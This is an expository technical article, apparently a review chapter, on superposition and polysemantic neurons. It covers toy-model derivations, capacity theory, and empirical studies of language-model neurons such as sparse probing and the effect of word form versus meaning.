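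Training adjusts *W* and *b* to make this loss as small as possible:

*L* = Σₓ Σᵢ *I*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′)²

The researchers choose *I*ᵢ, the importance of feature *i*. An error of 0.3 adds 0.09 to the loss if the feature has importance 1, but only 0.009 if it has importance 0.1. The differences in importance imitate real networks, where some features help more than others. A detector for floppy ears, for instance, is very useful to a classifier of dog breeds.

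For comparison, Elhage and colleagues trained a version without the ReLU. However sparse the features were, this linear network represented the *m* most important ones, gave each its own dimension, and dropped the rest. With the ReLU, the network did the same if all the features were active all the time, but not if they were sparse. One experiment used 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. As *p* fell, the network represented more than 5 features, at first by placing two arrows in exactly opposite directions. The less important features shared dimensions first, and at very small *p* all the features did. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

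### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case, with two equally important features and a hidden layer of a single number, shows why rare features can share that number.

One option is to store them as +1 and −1, with no bias. Then *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁). If only the first feature is active, at 0.7, then *h* is 0.7 and the outputs are 0.7 and 0, which is correct. If only the second is active, *h* is negative and the outputs are again correct. If both are active, both outputs are too low by the smaller of the two values. For example, with values of 0.7 and 0.4, *h* is 0.3 and the outputs are 0.3 and 0, so each is too low by 0.4.

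The smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 has probability density 2(1 − *t*), so the average of its square is

∫₀¹ *t*² · 2(1 − *t*) d*t* = 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6

Both features are active with probability *p*², and the error then occurs in both outputs, so the expected loss is *p*² × 2 × 1/6 = *p*²/3.

The other option is to give the whole dimension to the first feature, which the network then reproduces perfectly. The hidden layer has no information about the second feature, so the network does best by always outputting that feature's mean, *p*/2, which the bias can supply. The loss is then the variance of the second feature, *p*/3 − *p*²/4, where *p*/3 is the mean of its square and *p*²/4 is the square of its mean.

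| *p* | Sharing the dimension | Giving it to one feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.0308 |
| 4/7 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.083 |

At *p* = 0.1, the loss from sharing is about a ninth of the loss from not sharing. If both features are always active, it is four times as large. The two losses are equal at *p* = 4/7, or about 0.57, so sharing is better at least for every *p* below that. The true limit is somewhat higher because the shared arrangement can be improved. A slightly positive bias, for example, recovers part of what the network loses when both features are active.

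The threshold depends on importance. If the second feature has importance *I* below 1, sharing gives a loss of (1 + *I*)*p*²/6, while dropping the second feature gives a loss of *I*(*p*/3 − *p*²/4). Sharing gives the lower loss when *p* is below 4*I*/(2 + 5*I*). For a feature a tenth as important as its partner, this threshold is 0.16, so an unimportant feature has to be much rarer before sharing is better than dropping it.

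Elhage and colleagues had missed a third arrangement. In a comment published with their paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly for a network without biases. When both features are important and often active, the best solution can give both the same weight, about 1/√2, so that each output is the average of the two values. McGrath called this the "confused feature" regime. When the features are equally important, its expected loss is *p*/3 − *p*²/4, the same as from dropping one feature and predicting its mean.

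### Interference

Why does the ReLU make such a difference? Adapting earlier work on linear networks, Elhage and colleagues wrote the linear network's loss approximately as

Σᵢ *I*ᵢ (1 − ‖*W*ᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *I*ⱼ (*W*ⱼ · *W*ᵢ)²

The first sum, which "Toy Models of Superposition" calls the feature benefit, is smallest when every feature has an arrow of length 1. The second sum is the interference, which arises whenever two arrows are not at right angles, because activating one feature then changes the readout of the other. If two features of importance 1 share a dimension as +1 and −1, the interference is 1 in each direction, or 2 in total. Dropping one feature adds only 1 to the loss, so sharing doesn't help a linear network.

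In the network with a ReLU, suppose that exactly one feature is active, at full strength. The loss is then

Σᵢ *I*ᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖*W*ᵢ‖² + *b*ᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *I*ⱼ ReLU(*W*ⱼ · *W*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ)²

The product of +1 and −1 is negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero and the interference adds nothing to the loss. When *p* is small, most nonzero inputs contain a single feature, so the loss on these inputs determines the solution.

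Interference is harder to avoid with more features. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with five features and two dimensions. When the features were always active, it kept the two most important ones at right angles. At *p* = 0.2 it kept four, as two opposite pairs, and at *p* = 0.1 it kept all five, with their arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.31. All other pairs are 144 degrees apart, with a dot product of −0.81. The table shows *W*ᵀ*Wx* for a perfect pentagon, before the bias and the ReLU, with the features numbered in order around the pentagon.

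| Active features | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only feature 1 is active, the ReLU removes the two negative values, and a bias of −0.31 would also remove the two false positives. The bias also lowers the correct value, so the trained networks had slightly longer arrows to compensate. None of this fixes the last row, where features 1 and 3 are active but feature 2, which is absent, has the highest value.

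Overlaps also make a network easier to fool. Someone who knows the overlaps can add small amounts of many features that all push one readout in the wrong direction. Elhage and colleagues tried this with changes limited to a tenth of the average input's length. They found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, rising in step with the number of features per dimension.

Five arrows in a plane have to overlap heavily, but a space with many dimensions has room for far more arrows with little overlap. The overlap between two arrows of length 1 is their dot product, a sum of *m* terms, one for each dimension. For two random arrows, about half the terms are positive and half negative, so they mostly cancel. The result is typically about 1/√*m* in size, or 0.016 in a layer with 4,000 dimensions. The probability that it exceeds some limit ε in either direction is at most 2e^(−*m*ε²/2).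 Since *N* arrows form about *N*²/2 pairs, there must be a set of *N* arrows with no pair above the limit if *N* is below e^(*m*ε²/4). With 4,000 dimensions, this allows about 22,000 arrows for a limit of 0.1 and more than 10¹⁷ for a limit of 0.2.

These numbers don't show how many features a layer can use, because small overlaps add up. If ten features are active and each overlaps by 0.1 with an eleventh, the eleventh may look fully active when it is absent. Elhage and colleagues derived an upper limit for their model from results in compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering lists of mostly zeros from a few measurements. If each feature is active with a fixed probability *p*, the number of features can grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions, with a maximum ratio of the order of 1/(*p* log(1/*p*)). Lowering *p* from 0.01 to 0.001 raises this limit about sevenfold.

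### Phase changes and fractions of a dimension

In the worked example, the better arrangement changes abruptly at *p* = 4/7, from weights of 1 and −1 to weights of 1 and 0. The loss is continuous there, but its slope drops from 0.38 to 0.05. Physicists call this kind of switch a first-order phase change. Elhage and colleagues looked for it in trained networks by varying *p* from 1 to 0.01 and the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10. They trained ten networks for each combination and discarded the worst. The results fell into three regions with mostly sharp borders. The network ignored the second feature in one region, stored it in superposition in another, and gave it the whole dimension in the third.

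McGrath's exact solution shows that some of the transitions are smooth, which explains a blurry patch where the three regions meet. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that his group had reproduced the diagrams but that they looked quite different with other activation functions. The borders are therefore specific to this model and are a poor basis for predicting when a real network will superpose its features.

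To measure how much room each feature gets, Elhage and colleagues defined its dimensionality:

*D*ᵢ = ‖*W*ᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (*Ŵ*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)²

Here *Ŵ*ᵢ is the feature's arrow rescaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all the features, including feature *i* itself. The numerator measures how fully the network represents the feature, and the denominator measures how many features share its direction. A feature at right angles to all the others has *D* = 1. Each feature in an opposite pair has *D* = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In the pentagon the denominator is 1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81² = 2.5, so each feature has 2/5 of a dimension, and the five together use exactly two dimensions. Shi and colleagues point out in their survey that Scherlis and colleagues defined the same quantity in 2022, calling it capacity, and proved that its sum over all features can't exceed the number of dimensions.

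When a network had to fit 400 equally important features into 30 dimensions, the average number of dimensions per feature stayed at 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity, instead of falling smoothly as the features became sparser. This happened because the network arranged the features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Individual features also clustered at 3/4 when four of them formed a tetrahedron, 2/3 when three formed a triangle, and 2/5 when five formed a pentagon. During training, the loss dropped suddenly when features jumped from one fraction to another.

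Elhage and colleagues wrote that some of this seemed "too elegant to be true" and suspected that it was partly peculiar to their model. Later work supports this suspicion. Shi and colleagues report that a model with a quadratic activation function can put many features into one large block instead of the small polygons that the ReLU model forms, and that correlated data can produce clusters and cycles.

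In the toy models, features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions, where interference does the least harm. Features that always occurred together tended to be at right angles. If there was no room for that, their arrows lay side by side, and if there was even less room, they merged into one. Olah and colleagues had suggested in 2020 that cars and dogs can share neurons because they rarely appear in the same picture, which is the same effect. Because of this effect, different networks may combine the same unrelated things, so a combination that recurs in several networks is not necessarily a single concept.

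### From directions to neurons

So far, the model has superposition but no polysemantic neurons, because its hidden layer has no privileged basis. For any rotation *O*, (*OW*)ᵀ(*OW*) = *W*ᵀ*W*, so rotating all the arrows together leaves the outputs unchanged. A single coordinate would respond to several features, but which ones would depend on the rotation.

To obtain neurons, Elhage and colleagues applied a ReLU to the hidden layer as well:

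*h* = ReLU(*Wx*)

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

This gives the layer a privileged basis, and each weight in *W* now connects a feature to a particular neuron. Three features can share two such neurons. For example, suppose cats have the arrow (1, −1), cars (−1, 1) and lamps (1, 1), and the biases are 0, 0 and −1. Each feature is either absent or fully present.

| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Cat output | Car output | Lamp output |
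|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| car | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| lamp | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| cat and car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network correctly identifies the object in every picture that contains only one, but misses both objects in the last picture. Neuron 1 responds to cats and lamps, and neuron 2 responds to cars and lamps, so both are polysemantic.

Elhage and colleagues found a code of this type, with two neurons representing three features, in a trained network with ten features and five neurons. Each feature was three quarters as important as the one before. These small networks were hard to train, so the researchers trained 1,000 for each setting and examined the one with the lowest loss.

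| *p* | Neurons for one feature | Neurons for several features | Features represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.04 or less | 0 | 5 | 10 |

In the sparsest case, each feature corresponds to a pair of neurons, and five neurons form exactly ten pairs. At intermediate sparsity, the same layer contains both neurons that are easy to label and neurons that can't be labeled, and the easily labeled ones represent the most important features. Because both kinds have the same cause in this model, researchers who found clear concept detectors and those who found neurons that respond to both cats and cars may have been looking at different parts of the same arrangement.

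The researchers acknowledged a weakness in this second model. Its task is only to copy the features, and the ReLU in the hidden layer doesn't help with that. If the hidden layer also has a bias, training makes the bias large enough to keep all the neurons above zero, so the ReLU changes nothing and the privileged basis disappears.

### Computing in superposition

A layer in a real network has to compute new things, not just copy old ones, so Elhage and colleagues also trained a network to output the absolute value of each feature. The features now ranged from −1 to 1, and the weights into and out of the hidden layer could differ. Computing the absolute value exactly takes two ReLU neurons per feature, because |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). A network with three features and six neurons learned this solution.

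Next they gave the network 100 features and only 40 neurons, enough for 20 features if no two features share a neuron. At *p* = 0.3 and above, every neuron served one feature. At *p* = 0.03, a few neurons served many unimportant features at once, and at *p* = 0.001 all the neurons were highly polysemantic. The network was therefore doing useful, though approximate, computation with neurons that mixed many features.

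At intermediate values of *p*, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activate such a neuron most would see just one feature and call the neuron monosemantic, because the others would appear only at lower activations.

"Toy Models of Superposition" also explains how some of this sharing works. One neuron might take in two features with weights of 2 and −1/2 and pass its activation on to their outputs with weights of 1/2 and 2. If the first feature is 1, the activation is 2, which adds 1 to the first output, as it should, but also 4 to the second. If the second feature is −1, the activation is 1/2, which adds 1 to the second output and only 1/4 to the first. Most of the interference therefore goes from the first feature to the second output. Whenever the first feature would raise the second output, another neuron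 inhibits that output strongly enough to make its total negative, and the final ReLU sets it to zero.

A layer needs many more neurons to compute features than to store them. If only a few features are active at a time, the number of on-off features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width. Shi and colleagues describe a proof by Adler and Shavit (2024) that sets a much lower limit for computing pairwise ANDs, outputs that are on only if two particular inputs are both on. A network of fixed depth, with layers of width *m* and a fixed number of bits per weight, can compute only about *m*²/log *m* of these outputs if the same design has to work for any choice of outputs. A particular choice may need fewer neurons. Adler and Shavit also built a network that comes close to this limit, so a layer can still compute far more outputs than it has neurons.

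Training won't necessarily find a network that can be constructed by hand. Shi and colleagues trace a dispute about this through three studies. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained 50 neurons to compute a ReLU for each of 100 features, and the network did better than one that computes 50 perfectly and ignores the rest. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found that the set-up had accidentally mixed some of each feature into the targets for the others, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained a network on clean targets. With the usual squared error, it computed half of the features and ignored the rest. When they raised the errors to the fourth power, which penalises a few large errors much more than many small ones, the network computed all 100 approximately. Each feature then used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten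 to twelve features. So whether a network computes in superposition depends on how training penalises errors as well as on how sparse the features are.

### What a decoder can read back

In all of these results, whether a layer represents a feature depends on the method used to read it, called the decoder. The toy model's decoder is a linear map followed by a bias and a ReLU. Shi and colleagues organise the theory of superposition by type of decoder. Besides the toy model's type, which sparse autoencoders also use, they distinguish purely linear decoders, decoders that search for the sparsest explanation of *h*, and unrestricted decoders.

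When two features share one dimension, *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, the best linear decoder of *h* can explain only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. Its total loss is *p*/3 − *p*²/4, the same as for dropping one feature, so sharing the dimension has no benefit with a linear decoder. The ReLU decoder explains about 95% of the variance at *p* = 0.1, and more as the features become rarer. A linear probe that does badly on this layer would therefore be poor evidence that a feature is missing.

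With many features, the width a layer needs depends on the decoder. Suppose that up to *k* features are active at once and the decoder must work for every possible combination. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Garg and colleagues that a single linear map needs a width that grows nearly with the square of *k*. Candès and colleagues had shown in 2006 that a decoder that searches for a sparse explanation needs a width that grows roughly in proportion to *k*, provided that the arrows are suitably arranged. Ten times as many active features would then require about a hundred times the width for the linear map and about ten times the width for the sparse decoder. For a fixed *k*, though, the number of candidate features that even the linear map can read can grow exponentially with the layer's width.

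Superposition depends on an assumption about which combinations of features occur, because otherwise different combinations can land on the same point and no decoder can tell them apart. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with colours, in which red, green and blue are three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A dark red with a third of the full amount of red and nothing else lands on the same point as a salmon with full red and two thirds each of green and blue. If a colour may contain at most two of the three, each point belongs to only one colour.

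Ivanitskiy and colleagues then proved conditions under which the toy model's own decoder works. In their simplified task, each feature is either 0 or 1, and the decoder only has to identify which features are active. If the arrows are spread out evenly enough and the active features are random, the decoder almost always succeeds with up to about *m*/log *n* features active at once. If it must succeed for every combination, it can handle only about √*m* active features.

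They illustrate this with 50 features in 25 dimensions, arranged so that any two arrows have an overlap of 1/7 or −1/7. With three features active, an absent feature's signal can reach at most 3/7, while an active one's can't fall below 1 − 2/7 = 5/7. A bias between these values, followed by a ReLU, always separates them. With four active, both signals can be 4/7 and the guarantee fails. The decoder still correctly identifies six active features in one of the paper's examples, since the overlaps rarely all point the wrong way. The proofs also explain the small negative biases that Elhage and colleagues saw in their trained networks. The bias pushes the weak false signals below zero, and the ReLU removes them.

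These results give only growth rates, but the constants matter at realistic sizes. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the theorem about random combinations guarantees 99% success only if fewer than four features are active on average. The real limit is presumably higher, but nobody has proved it.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, measured how much superposition can reduce the loss. They studied almost the same network, but with an odd power such as the cube in place of the ReLU, no bias, equally important features, and values that are as often negative as positive. Without superposition, or with a linear decoder, the network can reduce its loss by at most on the order of *pm*. With superposition and the cube, the reduction can be on the order of *pm*³ if there are more than *m*³ features. They proved this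 for very sparse features, with *p* below roughly 1/*m*³, where their upper and lower bounds agree. For larger *p* the bounds differ, and their simulations with 10 and 15 dimensions did not show which is closer to the true value.

### What the toy models assume

The central result of 2022 is well supported for toy models. Ordinary training can produce a network that represents more features than it has dimensions, and polysemantic neurons can result. Sachan and McGrath reproduced the basic results independently, as did Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI. Because the researchers chose the features themselves, they didn't have to rely on top examples or on anyone's judgement of what a neuron means.

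But Elhage and colleagues also built the conditions for superposition into the data. There were more features than dimensions, each feature was a separate quantity, and in most experiments the features were rare and independent of one another. The layer added together one vector for each feature. The network was trained only to reproduce the features or their absolute values with a small squared error, whereas a language model is trained to predict text, which doesn't reward keeping a feature that doesn't help. They called it "very unclear" which findings would carry over to real networks. They expected superposition and the mixture of readable and unreadable neurons to do so, but were much less sure about the geometry.

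The toy models also don't show that polysemantic neurons always come from a shortage of dimensions. According to Shi and colleagues, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) found that random starting weights can lead two features to share a neuron even in a network with room for all its features.

The toy models provide a mechanism by which neurons can be opaque. They don't support the claim that features are opaque, because anyone who knows *W* can read every feature in these networks as a direction. In a trained network, however, nobody knows *W*. Elhage and colleagues saw two basic ways around this, which could be combined. One was to train networks without superposition. A penalty on the size of the hidden activations easily does this in the toy models, but it raises the loss, and they expected the increase to be large in a real network. The other was to search for the directions after training,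 using the kind of sparse coding that Arora and colleagues had applied to word embeddings. Elhage and colleagues estimated that for a large language model, this would mean starting from a table of the activations of millions of neurons on billions of words or word fragments, and perhaps looking for a thousand times as many directions as neurons.

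## 2022–2026: How much superposition explains in trained networks

The toy models of 2022 show that a shortage of dimensions can produce polysemantic neurons, but not that it produced the neuron that responds to cats and cars. Several other causes would produce neurons that look the same to a researcher, and some of them don't require a shortage.

### Mixed responses without a shortage of dimensions

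Suppose two neurons, S and T, both have an activation of 1 for a picture with neither a cat nor a car in it. A cat raises both activations by 1, and a car lowers S by 1 and raises T by 1.

| Picture | S | T | (S + T)/2 − 1 | (T − S)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| car | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| cat and car | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

T goes up by 1 for a cat and by 1 for a car, so it counts as polysemantic. It responds to both because the features lie at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. But the cat and car arrows are at right angles to each other, and the last two columns show both features correctly in every picture, including the one that contains both. The layer has two features and two dimensions, so it doesn't need superposition.

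Now suppose lamps add (1, 0), so the layer has three features in two dimensions. The cat column gives 0.5 for a picture that shows only a lamp, and no other choice of weights reads all three features correctly. But T doesn't respond to lamps and responds to cats and cars exactly as before, so someone who studies only T can't tell the two layers apart.

For this reason, Shi and colleagues say that a collection of neuron labels doesn't establish how many features a layer has or how their directions are arranged. They propose counting the overlapping features that a single decoder can recover to a stated accuracy, then dividing by the number of dimensions. A result above 1 would show that the layer holds more features than dimensions.

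In a ReLU layer, a car could not lower S if S rested at 0, because ReLU allows no negative activations. When all neurons rest at 0 and each feature can occur alone, no arrow has a negative entry, and two such arrows are at right angles only if they share no neurons. A pure rotation therefore needs some neurons that rest above 0, which makes it a less likely explanation where most neurons are silent on most inputs.

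Chance can also put two features on one neuron. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) call this incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*. The weights are random before training, so each feature starts slightly stronger on some neuron than on the others. Training then strengthens the feature's strongest connection, especially if it also penalises the total size of the activations. The feature ends up on that neuron, even if another feature has landed there too.

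With *n* features and *m* neurons, two given features start on the same neuron with probability 1/*m*. In about half of these cases they start with opposite signs, and the neuron can continue to represent both, one with positive values and the other with negative values. Across all pairs of features, this gives roughly *n*²/(4*m*) shared neurons. For 256 features, that is 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096, and toy networks of these sizes followed the trend. Widening the layer therefore makes sharing rarer but doesn't rule it out. Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons' activity can have the same effect as the penalty.

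The directions overlap here as they do in superposition, but the network had room to keep them apart. The overlap doesn't increase the loss in these toy networks, because each training example contains only one feature. If the two features often occurred together, training would favor separating them.

A network may also mix inputs because a computation requires it. The product of two numbers can be written as *xy* = ((*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)²)/4, so a network can multiply with two neurons that square their inputs, one for *x* + *y* and one for *x* − *y*. Both neurons respond to both numbers, although two neurons would be enough to represent the numbers separately. These neurons resemble the cells with mixed selectivity that neuroscientists found in monkeys. According to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, neuroscientists usually call polysemanticity mixed selectivity,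 but Shi and colleagues reserve the term for responses to combinations of task variables.

Finally, a neuron in a language model may respond to a word regardless of its meaning. A neuron that detects only the word "bank" would be active for both a river bank and a savings bank, so it would seem to combine two concepts.

| Cause | Do features outnumber dimensions? | Evidence that would support it |
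|---|---|---|
| superposition | yes | a decoder reads back more features than the layer has dimensions |
| rotation | no | turning the axes gives each feature its own axis |
| accident of training | no | other random starting weights pair up other features |
| mixing for a computation | not necessarily | later layers use the combination itself |
| shared word form | not necessarily | the unrelated inputs contain the same word |

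More than one of these causes can act on the same neuron.

### Which features get their own dimension

In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) predict which features should share dimensions in superposition. They define a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension it gets. Giving a feature more capacity lowers the loss, but the total can't exceed the number of dimensions. At the best allocation, all features that share dimensions would therefore benefit equally from a little more capacity. A feature gets a full dimension if, even with one, it would benefit more than these from extra capacity, and it gets none if even its first bit of capacity would help less.

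They solved this exactly for a small network that has to compute a weighted sum of squares, *y* = Σ *v*ᵢ*x*ᵢ², where *v*ᵢ is the importance of feature *i*. The network has fewer neurons than there are features, and each neuron squares a weighted sum of the inputs. If the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

(*k* − 1) Σᵢ (‖*W*ᵢ‖² − *v*ᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (*W*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)²

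The first sum measures how badly the network represents each feature, and the second measures interference. *k* is the kurtosis, here the average of *x*ᵢ⁴, which is large when a feature is usually zero and occasionally far from it. For a feature that is active with probability *p* and always has the same size when active, *k* is 1/*p*. Interference therefore counts for less, relative to leaving features out, when features are rare.

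When *k* is above 3, the best capacity for feature *i* is

*C*ᵢ = ((*k* − 1)/(*k* − 3)) · *v*ᵢ/λ − 2/(*k* − 3)

with anything below 0 raised to 0 and anything above 1 cut to 1. The value of λ is whatever makes the capacities add up to the number of neurons. If *p* is 0.2, then *k* is 5 and the formula becomes 2*v*ᵢ/λ − 1. For four features and two neurons, λ = 1 gives:

| Importance | Capacity |
|---|---|
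| 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1/2 |
| 0.75 | 1/2 |
| 0.4 | 0 |

The most important feature gets a dimension to itself, the middle two share one, and the last gets none. When *k* is 3 or less, sharing never helps, so each feature gets either a whole dimension or none. Scherlis and colleagues found that the same calculation predicted the behaviour of small networks with several other activation functions.

Capacity describes how directions overlap, not which neurons look mixed. Rotating all the arrows together changes neither the capacities nor the output of this network, so even a feature with a full dimension may be spread over both neurons. Scherlis and colleagues draw rotated arrows and overlapping arrows as two routes to polysemantic neurons, but they study only overlap.

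### Sparse probing in language models

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) looked for superposition in trained language models using sparse probes, which are classifiers limited to a few neurons. If a probe can detect a feature from one neuron, that neuron may be dedicated to the feature, but if it needs several, the feature may be spread across them. The study probed for more than 100 features in the MLP neurons of seven models from the open Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

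Their best evidence for superposition comes from 21 compound words that mean something different from their parts, such as "social security". Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a model has to detect when two tokens form a compound. The researchers found many single neurons that seemed to detect one compound almost perfectly. But on a much larger sample of text, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to "prime factors" and also to a phrase beginning "International Coven". In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 examples that activated it most strongly came from German words that begin with "Schönhe", so a researcher who read only those 20 would have missed most of what the neuron does.

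A group of such neurons can still identify a phrase. Gurnee and colleagues show three neurons from one layer that all respond to "social security", though each also responds to other inputs, sometimes more strongly. Adding the three activations separates the phrase almost perfectly from every other token combination they observed. To use invented numbers, "social security" might activate each neuron at 2, for a total of 6, while an unrelated phrase activates one at 5 and the others at 0, for a total of 5.

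Phrases are good candidates for superposition because there are many of them and they rarely occur at the same position in a text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, while the largest Pythia model in the study has about 524,000 neurons across all its layers. Only one of those pairs can end at any given position.

The researchers also looked for signs of superposition in the weights. In toy models, neurons in superposition have large input weights and strongly negative biases. In the Pythia models, this combination was much more common in the first quarter of the layers than in later ones. But a neuron that detects only one two-word phrase also needs a negative bias, to stay inactive when just one of the words is present. The pattern is therefore consistent with superposition but doesn't rule out dedicated phrase detectors.

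The study also does not count features. The compound-word examples come from layers with 8,192 neurons each, and a layer of that size could represent 21 phrases without superposition. The argument for superposition rests on the many other phrases that activate the same neurons, and nobody has shown that a decoder can read back more than 8,192 of them. Gurnee and colleagues argue that superposition implies polysemantic neurons, since a layer with more features than neurons must have neurons that respond to several features. S and T show that polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition.

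The researchers also raise a related difficulty. A feature that one neuron detects badly and several detect well may be in superposition, or it may be a combination of simpler features that have their own neurons. A model could detect athletes with one neuron for each sport, and the researchers could recognise this case because only one of the neurons responds to any given athlete. But a model could also detect living female football players by combining separate neurons for "living", "female" and "football", and the researchers can't distinguish this from superposition with a sparse probe.

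In the middle layers, the researchers found neurons that seem dedicated to one feature, such as French text or code in the programming language Go. These features apply to long stretches of text and matter for predicting almost every word in them, so capacity theory predicts that they get their own neurons. The researchers did not claim to have proved that these neurons have only one meaning, because the French neuron also responds to French names in other languages, and a very rare second meaning would be almost impossible to find.

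Larger models concentrated features in fewer neurons on average, which also agrees with the theory, because a model with more neurons has less need to share them among features. But many features showed no such trend, and some became more spread out. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a larger model might replace one neuron for capital letters with separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and words capitalized for emphasis online.

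These models are now old and small. The researchers expected their basic findings to carry over to models such as GPT-4, but noted that their largest model was less than a tenth the size of the best models of 2023 and that all seven came from one family.

### Words and meanings

In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) measured how much of the apparent mixing comes from neurons that respond to a word's form. They took sentences from SemCor, a collection in which people have marked the sense of each word, and chose 407 nouns and verbs with at least two clearly different senses each. They compared the MLP activations for four kinds of sentence pairs.

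| Pair | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" (money), "bank" (money) | "bank" (money), "bank" (river) |
| Different words | "bank" (money), "lender" | "bank" (money), an unrelated word |

In all nine models tested, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, activations were more alike for the same word with different meanings, such as the two senses of "bank", than for different words with the same meaning, such as "bank" and "lender". The reverse would be expected if activations mainly tracked meaning. In LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model, the average similarity was 0.117 for same-word pairs and 0.076 for same-meaning pairs, on a scale where identical patterns score 1.

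They divide this gap by the gap between the most similar kind of pair (same word, same meaning) and the least similar (different word, different meaning). A positive ratio means that sharing a word raises similarity more than sharing a meaning does. In GPT-2 the ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so later layers depend less on the word itself. It stayed above zero in every layer of every model tested.

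These averages don't show how many neurons have been wrongly labelled polysemantic. To estimate that, Ait Hou and Hwa looked in GPT-2 for form detectors, neurons that respond reliably to one word and less to others. About 67% of them barely distinguished the word's two senses, and only 0.1% distinguished them strongly. Correcting a standard polysemanticity score for form detectors reclassified 6.5% of the neurons it had flagged as polysemantic in layer 6, and 10.4% on average across layers. The researchers call this a conservative lower bound because it considers only the 50 strongest form detectors for each word, about 1.6% of a layer.

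The paper concludes that a "substantial portion" of measured polysemanticity comes from neurons responding to the same word in different senses, but its own correction leaves the classification of about nine in ten flagged neurons unchanged. It also reports that about 57% of the input pairs that activate a flagged neuron share a word form, though it measured this only on inputs containing words with several senses. A shared word can't explain the Pythia neuron that responds to "prime factors" and "International Coven", which have no word in common. A word-form detector can also be in superposition with detectors for other words.

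Ait Hou and Hwa tested whether the distinction matters to the model by fixing groups of 142 GPT-2 neurons at their average activation and measuring perplexity, which rises as the model predicts the text less well. Fixing the neurons selective for the second sense of a word raised perplexity by 2.62 on sentences with that sense and by 0.10 on sentences with the first. Fixing the neurons selective for the first sense changed perplexity by 0.55 on sentences with that sense and by −0.10 on sentences with the second. But fixing a random group of the same size changed perplexity by −0.64 on sentences with the first sense, so only the effect for the second sense is clearly larger than the noise. Ait Hou and Hwa found the same confound in sparse autoencoders.

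### Nobody has measured the shares

Measured polysemanticity can have several causes at once. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) lists limited capacity, the splitting of words into tokens, and random starting weights. It counts a neuron as polysemantic if it is among the 30% most active for more than one class. In GPT-2, the most active neurons for positive and negative reviews in IMDB, a collection of film reviews, overlapped by more than 60%, compared with about 30% expected by chance. But both classes consist of film reviews, so a neuron that responds to discussion of films would count as polysemantic by this measure.

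Shi and colleagues (2026) report that a survey by Bereska and Gavves (2024) discussed rotation, redundancy caused by noise during training, and superposition as competing explanations, and adopted superposition as a working hypothesis. Shi and colleagues conclude that the relative contributions of these explanations in a trained model "have not been measured". The correction for word forms is the only number here that resembles such a measurement, but it covers one competing explanation in one small model and gives only a lower bound.

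The evidence from Pythia makes it likely that early layers of language models use superposition to detect phrases. The evidence is weaker for other layers and doesn't cover image classifiers, where researchers first described polysemantic neurons.

### Superposition and the ablation results of 2018

Superposition might also explain why Morcos and colleagues found that selective neurons were no more important than others. If features are spread over many neurons, no single neuron should matter much. This is an inference from the theory, and none of the studies above tests it.

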